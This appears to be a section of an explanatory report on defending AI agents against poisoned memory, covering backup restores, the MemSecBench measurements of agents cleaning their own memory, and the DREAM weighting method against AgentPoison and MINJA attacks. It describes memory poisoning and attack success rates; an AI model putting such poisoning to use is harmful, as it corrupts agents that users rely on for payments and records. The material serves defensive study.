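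Restoring a backup also removes legitimate changes made after the backup. The study included one such change in each test, and every successful restore removed it. In ordinary use, the median session changed one file or other stored object, though the average ranged from 0.15 to 2.09 depending on the kind of work. A firm that discovers record B a month late could lose many true records by restoring the store to its 1 April state.

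Restoring the memory store doesn't recall money or emails that the agent has already sent. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, warns that after a restore, an agent may repeat a task with a slightly different request, which the payment system may treat as a new payment. To prevent this, the software needs a separate record of completed payments that the restore doesn't change. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any way to roll back an agent's memory.

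### What deletion costs in true memories

Asking the agent to clean its own memory often damages true records. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 310 cases and 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model. After a false record had entered the store, the researchers asked the agent to repair its memory without telling it which record was false. They then compared the store before and after the repair instead of relying on the agent's report.

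On average, the agents removed the false information in 86.3% of cases, kept all the required true memories in 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%. So in about a third of the cases where they removed the false information, they also lost at least one true memory they should have kept. The table shows the percentage of cases in which GPT-5.5 did both.

| Memory system | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own files | 88 | 51 |
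| Mem0 | 86 | 62 |
| Mem0 with a graph | 87 | 35 |
| A-MEM | 93 | 24 |

A-MEM had the best result with one agent and the worst with the other, so a memory system can't be rated for repair separately from the agent that uses it. The researchers ran each case only once per combination of agent and memory system, and they counted the loss of even one unimportant memory as a failure. A model did most of the grading and agreed with human reviewers about 91% of the time.

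### Lowering a record's weight

A store can also make suspicious records harder to retrieve without deleting them. In October 2026, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, proposed a method of this kind called DREAM. Each record has a weight between 0 and 1, and searches rank records by

score = weight × cosine similarity to the question

Between tasks, the software adds a little random noise to each record's embedding and measures how stable the record is. If a record's stability is well below the store's average, the software marks it as suspicious and gradually lowers its weight. It restores weight to stable records that have proved useful in past tasks, so a true record that loses weight by mistake can recover, which isn't possible after deletion.

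Liu and colleagues assume that only a small fraction of the records are malicious. The method needs this assumption because it compares each record with the average, and if most records were poisoned, the honest ones could look abnormal. Across their tests of stores with 4 to 64 poisoned records, DREAM consistently had the lowest attack success rate of the methods compared.

With GPT-5.4-mini and one set of health records, DREAM reduced AgentPoison's success rate from 100% to 2.1% and raised accuracy on harmless tasks from 71% to 85%. It also reduced MINJA's success rate from 90.7% to 1.6%, but MINJA still succeeded in 12% of cases on general knowledge questions.

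It isn't clear why the method works so well. The stability score is the sum of three terms, which Liu and colleagues present as complementary, but one of them, "semantic coherence", is calculated only from another, the similarity between the original and noisy embeddings. In the AgentPoison test, leaving out the coherence term raised the attack success rate to 77%, but leaving out both coherence and similarity brought it back down to 2.1%.

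The published tests also don't cover a conflict like Northgate's. Records A and B have nearly the same embedding, so random noise would affect them about equally. Past usefulness wouldn't reliably distinguish them either, because a payment to the wrong account looks successful at first.
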